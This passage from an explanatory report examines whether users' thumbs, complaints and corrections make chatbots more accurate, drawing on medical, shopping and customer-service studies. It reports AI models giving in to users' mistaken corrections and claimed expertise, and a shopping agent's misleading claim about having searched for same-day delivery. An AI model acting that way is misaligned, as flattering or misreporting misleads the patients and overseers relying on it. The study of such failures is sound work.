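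The four good runs then declined, scoring between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, while the runs that used true outcomes stayed at about 62. At least 90% of the lessons in the four runs were still successes, but there were only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 in the true-outcome runs. Kongsilp doesn't know why the four runs declined. Too few lessons may partly explain it, but some earlier runs had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. A run that used true outcomes at the same slow rate would help to show whether the number of lessons was the cause.

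Learning from failed attempts did the most damage at the start. Across the three versions of the separate judge, seven of the 20 runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended their first two weeks with scores of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one finished below 28, and it had never learned anything. This comparison is more convincing than Kongsilp's broader finding that runs that learned from more failed attempts ended with lower scores, because a model that has already collapsed has few successes left to learn from.

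The shop results support only limited conclusions. The models mostly learned to finish buying something within the 15 steps they were allowed. They completed a purchase on 19% of test tasks before training and on 99% after two weeks of training on true outcomes, but the products they bought matched the requests no better than before. Kongsilp designed the shoppers and improved the judge after seeing how it had failed with them. The judge's labelling guide includes an example almost identical to the loafers case, so its success with these shoppers isn't an independent test.

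### When customers could not see the outcome

Kongsilp's last experiment is closer to the warfarin user's situation. The models acted as customer-service agents in τ²-bench, a set of simulated tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, played the customers. A task counted as a success only if the company's database ended in the right state. The customers couldn't see the database and had to judge by the conversation.

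Before any training, Kongsilp compared the judge's readings of 292 conversations with the actual outcomes. In the retail conversations, the judge found clear approval after 50% of successful tasks and 6% of failed ones. In the airline conversations, it found approval after 6% of successful tasks and 30% of failed ones, so the false approval rate *b* was higher than the true approval rate *a*. This may be partly because the right response to some airline requests is to refuse them, and customers rarely thank an agent for refusing.

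The models then practised on airline and retail tasks for 30 days. In the runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the judge accepted 232 conversations, but only 47 had succeeded. In the other 80%, the judge had interpreted the customers' reactions correctly, but the customers were mistaken about the outcome. For example, a customer might thank the agent even though it hadn't cancelled all of their flights.

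| 1.7-billion-parameter model, day 0 → day 30 | Learning from true outcomes | Learning from customers' reactions |
|---|---|---|
| All test tasks | 23% → 13% | 23% → 4% |
| Airline | 28% → 35% | 25% → 2% |
| Retail | 11% → 6% | 11% → 3% |
| Telecom (never practised) | 32% → 10% | 33% → 8% |

Even training on true outcomes lowered the overall score, to 13%, so the fall from 23% to 4% with customers' reactions can't all be due to the customers' mistakes. About three-quarters of the true-outcome training examples came from airline tasks, where the model succeeded most often, and it improved on those tasks while getting much worse at telecom. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 13% and 4% isn't statistically significant. The difference is clearer on airline tasks, where all three runs with true outcomes ended at 35%, while the runs with customers' reactions ended at 6%,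 0% and 0%.

The smaller model did no worse with customers' reactions than with true outcomes. Its overall score fell from 21% to 15% with reactions and to 13% with true outcomes. Kongsilp thinks it avoided the collapse because it learned from only about two conversations a day.

The study's main strength as a test of user feedback is its independent measure of success. It has no runs in which a model trained on the same attempts with the acceptances shuffled, and in customer service it also has no runs without training.

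AI agents can improve from yes-or-no feedback alone, so the failure wasn't due to how little information such feedback contains. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) had agents attempt 97 simulated banking tasks four times each, and told them after each attempt only whether it had succeeded. The agents wrote notes for later attempts, and their success rate was 1.6 times that of agents without notes. The feedback was always right because it came from a check of the bank's database. Using notes also left the underlying model unchanged, which avoids the loss of other skills that Kongsilp saw.

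### Gains from real conversations and purchases

More encouraging results have come from what real users wrote or bought. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on users' dissatisfaction, using a public collection of ChatGPT conversations in which GPT-4 had labelled the messages that expressed satisfaction or dissatisfaction. For about 10,500 conversations with a dissatisfied user, they took the answer the user had complained about as the bad example. The good example was a new answer that the model being trained generated after it was given the complaint. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

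The method raised the smaller model's score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, from 48.7 to 51.7, and the larger model's from 55.1 to 58.3. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares pairs of answers, the smaller model's win rate rose from 38% to 47% and the larger model's from 37% to 45%. Language models grade both tests, so the scores measure preference or judged quality, even on questions about mathematics or facts.

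Some of the gain probably comes from longer answers. After training, the smaller model's WildBench answers were about 10% longer and the larger one's about 22% longer. When AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length, the smaller model's gain shrinks from nine percentage points to three, and the larger one's from nearly nine to just over one.

Wang and colleagues also applied their method to a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than users, had scored the answers. The larger model improved slightly more on WildBench than it had with real users' complaints, and the smaller one slightly less. The two datasets contain different questions, so the comparison isn't a fair test, but it suggests that the method can produce similar gains without user feedback.

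Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy in *WildReward*. They used a language model to sort users' follow-up messages in real conversations by level of satisfaction, from outright rejection to explicit thanks. After discarding unclear cases, they trained a reward model on about 186,000 examples. It scored 65.6% on a test of choosing correct answers, higher than eight established reward models (60.6% to 64.4%), but was only about average on a test of predicting human preferences. We would expect the opposite if users' reactions taught it only what people like. Peng and colleagues suggest that users tend to complain about answers that are long and wrong.

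The researchers then used the reward model to train Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot model, and compared the results with those from ArmoRM, a reward model trained on conventional preference data.

| Test | Before training | With users' reactions | With ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 83.6% | 87.9% | 86.7% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 49.6% | 51.6% | 49.4% |
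| Questions from many academic and professional subjects (MMLU Pro) | 48.0% | 48.9% | 50.3% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 33.1% | 41.3% | 37.9% |

The first three tests have known correct answers, so the model became more accurate. But it improved most where a language model judged which answer was better, and least on MMLU Pro, which includes law and health and is the closest of these tests to a specialised field. The gain of two percentage points on MATH-500 means the model answered ten more questions correctly.

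It's harder to say how much of this came from the users. Peng and colleagues didn't train a version with shuffled reactions, and ArmoRM differs from their reward model in too many ways to stand in for that control. They also overrode some of the users' reactions. People often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, so the researchers had a language model find such complaints and correct the labels. It changed only about 572 labels, yet in a test with a smaller reward model, the corrections raised the share of cases in which the reward model preferred a justified refusal from 29% to 90%.

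*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used purchases on the Chinese shopping site JD.com as feedback. The researchers took about 7,000 conversations with the site's shopping assistant that had ended in a sale, and rewarded a model for placing the purchased product near the top of its recommendations. In new conversations, the model put the product the customer bought first 41% of the time, up from 27% before training. When the researchers removed only this reward from the training, the figure was 28%. This comparison, which the other recent studies lack, shows that the purchases caused the improvement.

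However, the improvement was in predicting what people would buy. A purchase is a stronger sign of approval than a click because it costs money, but a false claim about a product can still lead someone to buy it.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the model on complaints and requests that customers made during conversations. This raised the share of customers' concerns it resolved from 57% to 60%, as judged by another language model. One of their published examples shows why such judgments may not be reliable. A customer wanted an outfit that would arrive the same day, and the original assistant had listed several that would arrive the next day. The trained model told the customer it had looked for same-day delivery, then recommended outfits from two of the same brands. The judging model marked the problem as resolved, but the paper doesn't say whether those outfits would have arrived that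 day.

### The experiment that is missing

No public study appears to have both isolated the effect of real thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and measured accuracy in a specialised field. The table shows how far the main studies meet these two requirements.

| Study | What users supplied | Measured correctness independently | Compared with the same training without verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreutzer and colleagues | Star ratings | Yes | Yes |
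| Xu and colleagues | Thumbs clicks | Only by overlap in wording | Roughly |
| Kongsilp | Simulated reactions | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Complaints | No | No |
| Peng and colleagues | Follow-up messages | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Purchases | No | Yes |

Two medical studies come close to answering this question. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) analysed 107 pieces of feedback from clinicians who used an AI agent in their patient records system. Error reports fell from 79% of the feedback in September to 30% in December. But the developers used the feedback to fix the software themselves, and they also used it to measure progress.

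*Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (2026) measured a system's accuracy before and after it learned from corrections on 299 questions about clinical trials. The share of 1,201 new questions for which it got every row of the answer right rose from 67% to 76%. The researchers simulated the corrections from the reference answers, so the study doesn't show what real clinicians' feedback would have achieved. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down also contains much less information than a correction.

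A company with a popular chatbot could run the missing experiment by training one copy on users' real clicks on answers about medicines and another on shuffled clicks. Pharmacists would then grade answers from both without knowing which copy wrote them. Grading would probably be the main expense. In the earlier worked example with lay raters, 80% of all answers were correct, compared with 81.8% of those the raters approved. If the copy trained on real clicks reached 81.8% and the other stayed at 80%, pharmacists would have to grade about 7,500 answers from each copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking both copies the same questions would probably reduce that number.

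## What written corrections add to a bare thumb

A thumbs-down on the answer about ibuprofen would show that someone objected, but the company would have to guess why. Suppose the warfarin user shows the answer to a pharmacist, who could reply to the chatbot in three ways:

- "That's wrong."
- "The part about ibuprofen being safe for this patient is wrong."
- "Ibuprofen and warfarin together can cause serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice."

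"That's wrong" carries the same information as a thumbs-down. If an answer about a painkiller makes eight claims, the comment doesn't identify the wrong one, and the chatbot may change the dose or the advice about food instead. Naming the faulty claim leaves only that one to fix, and because it is either true or false, the chatbot can reverse it. The chatbot still has to find another painkiller, which the full correction supplies.

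Identifying one bad claim among eight equally suspect ones takes 3 bits of information, and choosing a replacement from four equally likely painkillers takes 2 more. The chatbot has to supply whatever the user leaves out. A brief hint may be enough if its training covered warfarin extensively, but it needs the full correction if its training didn't cover the drug interaction.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested how much a correction's effect depends on stating the right answer. Small open models answered short factual questions, and Tran took 81 cases in which one model was still wrong after being asked to answer again. Repeating the request fixed two of them, and starting a new chat fixed none. Stating the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. In the wider experiment, telling models "I think that's wrong" made them change their answers but didn't steer them towards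 the right one. Plausible wrong answers from the user also led models to abandon many correct ones, so the models may often have accepted an answer simply because the user gave it.

An explanation can help even if it leaves out the answer. In *Feedback Friction* (2025), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues gave models up to ten attempts at each problem. After each failure, the model received either the message "The answer is wrong!" or an explanation from another model that had access to the solution. With explanations, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick solved 22 of 30 competition mathematics problems, compared with 14 when told only that it was wrong. On graduate-level science questions, explanations raised its score from about 86% to 96.5%. Yet every model fell short of what it could have achieved by following all the feedback, mostly because it failed to act on clear, accurate explanations.

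### Complaints in real conversations

Chatbot users often write what they want changed without being asked. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, researchers at New York University labelled every user message after the first in about 110 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS, collected on the comparison website Chatbot Arena, and WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their chats. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of the 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of the 34 from WildChat. These counts include rephrased requests and requests for more detail, so many of the messages didn't correct an error. Some users also praised the chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused.

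The NYU team then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They used GPT-4o-mini, which was stronger than the models that had disappointed the users, to write two sets of new answers. They gave it only the original request for one set, and added the old answer and the complaint for the other. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate one set or the other.

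| Model and source of complaints | MT-Bench, without → with the complaint | WildBench, without → with the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 → 6.68 | 28.7 → 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 → 6.86 | 28.0 → 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 → 5.86 | 49.0 → 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 → 6.32 | 51.7 → 31.8 |

The complaints helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. On the longer, harder requests in WildBench, they lowered the score every time, and Vicuna scored below the 26.0 it had reached before any of this training. GPT-4 graded both tests, so neither directly measures accuracy.

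The drop may come from how the method uses a complaint. Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back, gets a yes, and replies, "I meant with warfarin." The new answer discusses warfarin, but the model learns to give it in response to a question that never mentioned the drug. The NYU team suggests that this kind of training encourages a model to guess at what users left unsaid, which hurts its answers when the request is already clear, as WildBench requests tend to be. A reward model's scores fit this explanation. In the LMSYS conversations, it scored the answer written using the complaint higher 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19% of the time when its input was the original request alone.

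Mislabelled data may also have contributed. A language model picked out the complaints used for training, and on the hand-labelled conversations it correctly distinguished positive, negative and no feedback only 55% of the time. Wang and colleagues' DRIFT raised WildBench scores by training on the contrast between rewritten and rejected answers, so the problem may lie more in the NYU team's method than in the complaints.

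### Errors planted on purpose

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* disputes the view that users' feedback is too noisy to be useful. The researchers, led from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, started with a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mostly about software and mathematics. Another model then planted four kinds of error in the answers: reversing cause and effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a piece of logic. In one example, a command to delete inactive users from a database loses the condition that limits it to inactive users, so it deletes every user.

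The model that planted each error also wrote three short user complaints about it, matching the pharmacist's three replies. A large model (Gemini 3 Flash) and a small one (Qwen3-8B) then revised the faulty answers with or without a complaint, and a third model checked whether the error was gone.

| What the reviser saw | Large model fixed the error | Small model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
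| "Wrong" | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem was | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its text reports a similar gap for the small model, 77.9% with the full correction and 42.7% without a complaint.

The full correction helped the small model most, probably because that model had more to learn from it. A bare "wrong" added only about three percentage points for the large model. The appendix breaks this down into gains of about six points on three kinds of error and a fall from 84.8% to 79.6% on reversed causes. The team tested the two vaguer complaints on only about 100 answers of each kind, so the fall or any one of the gains could be due to chance.

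The experiment probably understates the value of a thumbs-down, because the model had instructions to look for gaps and inaccuracies and improve the answer even without a complaint. Every answer also contained an error, so marking one as wrong added little information. In ordinary use, a chatbot usually revises an answer only after someone objects, and the objection helps distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

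All these revisions took place within a conversation. The researchers expect feedback to help in training too, but they didn't train a model on it. The NYU results show that a complaint can help fix one answer without being good training data for later ones.

### Why automated judges miss the corrected answer

The Hebrew University team also asked a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose the better of two revisions without seeing the complaint. For the large model's revisions, it preferred the one made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with feedback in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. That preference could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the error, so the researchers looked at the 205 cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed it. Gemini chose the corrected answer in only 54.6% of them, compared with 80.9% for the small model's revisions.

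When the judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only by the planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time, so it could detect the errors in this easier comparison. Two rewritten answers differ in many other ways. The ones written without feedback had more changes to tone, length and layout, which seem to have affected the judge's choices.

Judges are also more likely to miss errors they couldn't have fixed themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without help, and 72.2% when it needed the correction. The errors it needed help with were plausible to it, as the ibuprofen answer was to the patient. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did the original check of whether each error was gone, but it could see the correction then. A company that relies on an automated judge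 could therefore discard the corrections that taught its model something new.

Such blind spots might have hidden some improvement in the NYU experiment, where GPT-4 graded the answers without seeing any complaints. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem when it used complaints in WildChat to write better answers. GPT-4 often failed to prefer those answers until it received a checklist of what the user had wanted. But nobody graded the NYU models against known answers, so it isn't clear whether they had become more accurate.

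### When a resolved complaint is still a wrong answer

Because the errors were planted, the complaints about them were always correct. The Hebrew University team therefore repeated the experiment on 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations, after a language model had removed those that only expressed a personal preference. The large model resolved the complaint in 89% of cases when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't. The small model resolved it in 53% of cases with the feedback and 26% without.

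Here the automated check asked whether the revision had addressed the complaint, which favours a model that has read the complaint. The check also doesn't require the complaint to be right. If a patient objects to a correct warning about ibuprofen because they have taken it with warfarin for years, a revision that drops the warning could pass. The researchers acknowledge the measure is only approximate on real data. After correcting for chance, agreement between the check and human annotators was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints.

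That low agreement also weakens a result about automated judges. In real conversations where, according to the unreliable check, only the large model's revision with feedback had resolved the complaint, the judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time. Because the check could be wrong, the judge may sometimes have been right to prefer the other revision.

Shi and colleagues' evaluation has the same limit. Training on complaints raised their models' scores on three general tests, but language models graded all three, and the checklist measured whether an answer gave users what they had asked for. A checklist based on the patient's complaint would include removing the warning.

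Professionals often correct a tool's work without writing any feedback. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model at Tencent on the final code that programmers left wherever the tool had made a suggestion. Over five months, the share of suggestions accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The final code is a full correction by someone who has to use it, so it probably contains fewer errors than a casual complaint. However, acceptance is still a form of approval, and Dong and colleagues deliberately gave little weight to standard tests of whether code works. They warn that the final code may be a programmer's temporary "compromise". It could also contain a security flaw the programmer missed, which the model would then learn to reproduce.

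### When the user's correction is mistaken

A chatbot that readily accepts corrections will also accept some mistaken ones. Earlier evidence showed that users reward chatbots that agree with them, and a written correction also changes the answer directly. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, had nine models diagnose 1,391 written cases. A simulated patient then insisted on a different diagnosis over three messages without adding any symptoms. On average, the models adopted the patient's mistaken diagnosis 23.2% of the time, and 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the right one. Some also adopted a disease that the researchers had invented.

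When patients disagreed without naming a disease, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 65% of conversations. Some of those changes did no harm, because many of the cases were hard and the first diagnosis was often wrong, so the loss of accuracy on the easier cases, which came from medical exam questions, is a better measure. When the patient proposed a close alternative, accuracy on these cases fell by 11 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, the free models that many patients would use, each lost about 12 points. The researchers switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the results.

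Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, found a lower rate when the user challenged a correct medical answer only once. Five open models gave way in 7.0% of trials overall, with individual models ranging from 0.4% to 14.1%. The odds of giving way were 2.6 times as high when the user claimed to be a physician as when they claimed to be a layperson. Anyone can type that claim, so it is not a reliable reason to give way. Placing the verified answer in the model's instructions reduced the rate only from 7.8% to 6.3%.

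The wording of such a claim may also matter. In *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026), medical accuracy collapsed when users called themselves experts while suggesting a wrong answer. Accuracy held up much better when the expert's role appeared in the system prompt and the user's message contained only the suggestion.

Making models less likely to change their answers would not solve the problem, because they might then reject good corrections too. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) challenged five models' answers to mathematics problems, for example by asking "Are you sure?" On solvable problems, GPT-4o kept at least 99% of its right answers but corrected only about 5–10% of its wrong ones. A version of DeepSeek-R1 corrected 62–70% of its wrong answers but kept only 57–69% of its right ones. Since it had answered 95%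 of the problems correctly at first, asking "Are you sure?" about 1,000 of them would correct about 33 wrong answers and lose more than 400 right ones.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that some models challenge false statements, but often ambiguously, and that their replies did little to correct or prevent misconceptions among readers. A user who still believes a false statement may then submit it as a correction in their feedback.

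The earlier invented example shows how much the corrections depend on who writes them. Lay raters rejected 80 of the 800 correct answers and 40 of the 200 wrong ones, while experts rejected 40 correct answers and 160 wrong ones. Suppose everyone who rejects an answer writes a replacement, which is correct if the original was wrong and wrong if it was correct.

| How the chatbot treats corrections | Accuracy with lay corrections | Accuracy with expert corrections |
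|---|---|---|
| Ignores them all | 80% | 80% |
| Accepts them all | 76% | 92% |
| Accepts 90% of right ones and 30% of mistaken ones | 81.2% | 93.2% |

If the chatbot accepts every correction from lay raters, it spoils twice as many answers as it fixes. Even the more selective chatbot gains little from lay raters, because they approved 160 of the wrong answers and so wrote no corrections for them.

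## How expert judgement and checked outcomes can supplement user feedback

In the last example, a chatbot that accepted every correction from experts improved from 80% to 92% accuracy, while one that accepted every correction from lay raters got worse. But a company hears from far more patients than pharmacists, so it needs a way to combine a few reliable verdicts with many unreliable ones. It also needs a way to check some answers without relying on anyone's opinion.

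### Giving more weight to reliable raters

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining conflicting verdicts, such as several doctors' assessments of the same patient, when nobody knows who is right. Their model gives each rater their own true approval rate *a* and false approval rate *b*. It estimates these rates and the correctness of the answers together:

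1. Guess which answers are correct, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true and count how often each rater approved correct answers and wrong ones.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule. Each approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *a*/*b*, and each disapproval multiplies them by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*). Suppose 80% of a chatbot's answers are correct, so the odds start at 4 to 1. Three lay raters (*a* = 0.90, *b* = 0.80) approve an answer and one expert (*a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.20) disapproves:

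odds = 4 × (0.90/0.80)³ × (0.05/0.80) ≈ 0.36

The answer has only a 26% chance of being correct, although it won the vote by three to one. About 24 lay approvals would cancel the expert's objection and bring the chance back to 80%.

But if the patients all share the same misconception about ibuprofen, their approvals together provide no more evidence than one would, and the chance stays at about 22%.

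Shared misconceptions can also distort the estimates of who is reliable. These estimates depend on how well raters agree with one another, so if most raters have the same misconception, the pharmacist will appear to be the poor rater. The company can prevent this by including answers that experts have already checked and estimating everyone's rates from those, but this requires a lot of checking. To estimate a *b* of 0.80 to within five percentage points, the company needs about 250 wrong answers. If 20% of answers are wrong, experts must check about 1,250 to find that many, and if 5% are wrong, about 5,000.

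The method is also designed for answers rated by several people, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has one reader. A company would probably have to estimate one pair of rates for all patients and another for all pharmacists, and it would need better evidence that a user is a pharmacist than the user's own claim. Hostile users can also corrupt the signal by rating dishonestly, so the company should limit the influence of any one group of accounts.

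### When professionals do the clicking

Several hospitals have put rating buttons in AI tools that answer clinicians' questions about patients' records. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant at a university hospital in Brussels, which 28 physicians tried for a month before the whole hospital got access. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatEHR, which Stanford Medicine built for its own staff. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) analyses clicks on what appears to be the same system. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the University of California, San Diego, in which ten physicians used a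 tool that summarises patients' notes and had to rate every summary.

| Deployment | How often people gave ratings | Favourable share |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels, pilot | 5.8% of answers | 53% |
| Brussels, routine use | Less than 1% of answers | 47% |
| Stanford, first three months | About 5% of users | About two-thirds |
| Stanford, seven months | 1.6% of interactions | 61% in the last 19 weeks |
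| San Diego | Every summary | 64% |

Clinicians seldom click feedback buttons unless they have to. Griot and colleagues think the feedback rate was higher in the pilot because the physicians were volunteers who knew that researchers were watching. Large systems can still collect a useful number of expert ratings. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR*, a web page about the Stanford system, reports more than 150,000 sessions by July 2026.

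Even when a physician gives the feedback, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down alone can mislead about whether a statement is true. In Brussels, one physician clicked thumbs-up and then commented that the assistant had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on. Another clicked thumbs-down because the assistant had said that the patient's doctors were considering palliative care, which the notes didn't mention. The objection was fair, but the physician added that the statement was true.

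Kahl and colleagues also found critical comments on some summaries that physicians had rated positively. Across 147 comments, physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and made-up or erroneous information only 5 times. In one of those 5 cases, a summary described severe narrowing of a heart valve as moderate. The tool used the original GPT-4 and could read only a few notes at once, so newer tools probably leave out less. But Kahl and colleagues point out that missing information is harder to notice than false information, so the physicians may have overlooked some omissions.

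Stanford's figures come closest to comparing professionals' ratings with checked accuracy. For the most common task, summarising a patient's history, 73% of the ratings were thumbs-ups. Shah and colleagues also used an automated method to compare the claims in 719 summaries with the patients' records. They found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, of which 1.60 contradicted the record and 0.73 had no basis in it. Half the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the errors were concentrated in the other half. Some errors were probably trivial, and Shah and colleagues don't report whether the checked summaries had received a thumbs-up, so we can't calculate *a* and *b*. But the hospital could not have learned from the ratings alone how many errors there were.

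Professionals also differ in how they rate answers. In the cardiology department that Unell and colleagues examined, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 answers they rated, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. The physicians who gave reasons complained of false information and missing details, such as a patient's pacemaker. Physicians may have been stricter or asked harder questions, and their ten ratings could have come from only a few people. But a company that weighted every clinician equally might learn mostly from the least demanding ones. Registered nurses gave feedback much more often than average, while residents rarely did, though they used the system frequently.

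Software engineers' feedback can agree quite well with an independent review. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* describes AutoCommenter (2024), a Google tool that points out where code departs from best practice. Programmers rated 54% of its comments useful. Independent raters judged about 370 of the comments that had received feedback and found 60% useful. A comment can be correct without being useful, such as a reminder to end a sentence with a full stop. The raters noticed patterns among the useless comments, such as summaries that didn't explain why a guideline applied. Google used what it learned to raise the useful share to 80%.

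*Evaluation of an AI-Based Chatbot Providing Real-Time Feedback in Communication Training* found a similar match for a chatbot that trains mental health professionals. Experts judged 79% of its 1,108 pieces of feedback completely correct, and trainees agreed in 84% of their survey responses that its feedback was accurate.

However, users can get the average right without being able to tell which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and users approve 64 of the correct answers and 16 of the wrong ones. They approve 80% overall, which matches the true accuracy. But they approve correct and wrong answers at the same rate (*a* = *b* = 0.80), so a click gives the company no information about whether a particular answer is right.

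### Scoring criteria written by experts

A company can ask experts to write down what a good answer must contain, rather than have them rate each new answer. OpenAI took this approach in HealthBench (2025), a test for which 262 physicians wrote more than 48,000 criteria covering 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total.

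Criteria for the warfarin user's question might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Answer that recommends ibuprofen | Answer that warns but offers no alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding | +10 | No | Yes |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +6 | No | No |
| Advises checking with a pharmacist or doctor | +4 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a dose of ibuprofen | −10 | Yes | No |
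| Score | Maximum 20 | −50% | 70% |

Under criteria written by physicians, a chatbot's answer loses points for omissions, which a patient's thumbs-up can't penalise. The company can also reuse these criteria to score every new version of the chatbot without asking the physicians again.

Later studies, including the one that scored Google's AI Overviews against physicians' criteria, have applied expert criteria to products already in use. Researchers have also developed general checklists that don't need rewriting for each question. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) worked with three scientists to sort the errors in an AI system's answers about the scientists' own papers. They identified 20 kinds, including invented citations and events in the wrong order. One scientist noticed that an answer had confused the order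 of tests on a set of microphones, an error the system's developer had missed.

Ten other scientists then evaluated answers about their own papers. They readily noticed incorrect and incomplete answers without the checklist, which seemed to help them find subtle fabrications and citation errors they had overlooked. The researchers didn't include a comparison group that rechecked the answers without the checklist, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on them.

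Expert criteria cover only the situations the experts thought of, and Shah and colleagues argue that no set of tests can anticipate everything people will ask an open-ended chatbot. For fixed tasks, such as finding patients who might need hospice care, Stanford builds a set of cases that clinicians have already judged and repeats the test when the underlying model changes.

The other limit is that the language model applying the criteria can miss some kinds of failure. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) compared how a panel of three such models and two physicians classified 95 conversations. The categories were whether a chatbot gave in to a simulated emergency patient, refused appropriately or avoided the issue. The panel agreed almost perfectly with the physicians about which chatbots had given in. But it never used the label "avoided the issue", which one physician used for 5% of conversations and the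 other for 11%. A chatbot trained on that panel's scores could learn to avoid the issue without being penalised.

### When experts disagree

Companies can't treat an expert's verdict as the truth if another expert would give a different one. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine specialists who had scored AI-generated business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers tried to make a small language model reproduce each expert's scores, and its success varied widely from one expert to the next.

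Asking the experts to explain their judgements didn't help much. Lin and colleagues adjusted the model using information about each expert's background, then added the expert's written criteria. This made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for only one. The researchers suggest that experts may rely on knowledge they find hard to put into words. The experts also wrote their criteria after scoring the proposals, so their explanations may not match how they had decided.

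About three months later, experts scored some of the proposals again. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. All three figures are multiples of one-eighth, so the experts may have rescored as few as eight items, and a one-point change could reflect only a slight change of mind. Business proposals also have no correct score to check against, and a larger model might have learned the experts' habits better. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to copy an expert's taste than of whether pharmacists can agree on a dangerous drug combination.

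Experts agree more closely when they have a concrete question to answer. In *SycoEval-EM*, two physicians judged whether a chatbot had refused a patient appropriately, and their agreement score was 0.895, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026), clinicians didn't reliably agree on which of two pieces of AI feedback for therapists was better. They rated both kinds highly, though, so they may have disagreed because the two were similar in quality.

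A chatbot company has to decide what "correct" means for each kind of question. One pharmacist may suggest paracetamol for a sore back and another may prefer a heat pack. Both can be acceptable, and forcing a majority vote would wrongly label one an error. But if both pharmacists reject an answer because it ignores the risk of bleeding, the company can count it as wrong. It could ask experts separately whether an answer contains a dangerous error and which acceptable answer they prefer, and use only their verdicts on errors to measure correctness.

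Disagreement between experts also limits how closely a chatbot can match any one of them. If two experts are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors on yes-or-no questions, they will agree on 82% of them. A chatbot that agrees with one expert 82% of the time could be as accurate as the other expert.

### Choosing which answers experts should read

Thumbs-downs can help a company choose which answers its experts should review. In the earlier example, lay raters rejected 120 of 1,000 answers. If experts reviewed those 120, they would find 40 wrong answers, compared with about 24 in a random sample of the same size. But they would miss the other 160 wrong answers, which lay raters had approved.

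The company could find more of these by running an automated check on the approved answers. Suppose a program that looks up drug interactions flags half of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. Of the 880 approved answers, it would flag 80 wrong ones and 36 correct ones. Experts would read 116 answers, slightly fewer than the thumbs-downs, and would find twice as many errors as they would in the thumbs-downs.

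Experts should also review a random sample of answers, as Griot and colleagues recommend, to estimate how common errors are. If the true error rate were 20%, a sample of 400 would usually give an estimate within four percentage points of it.

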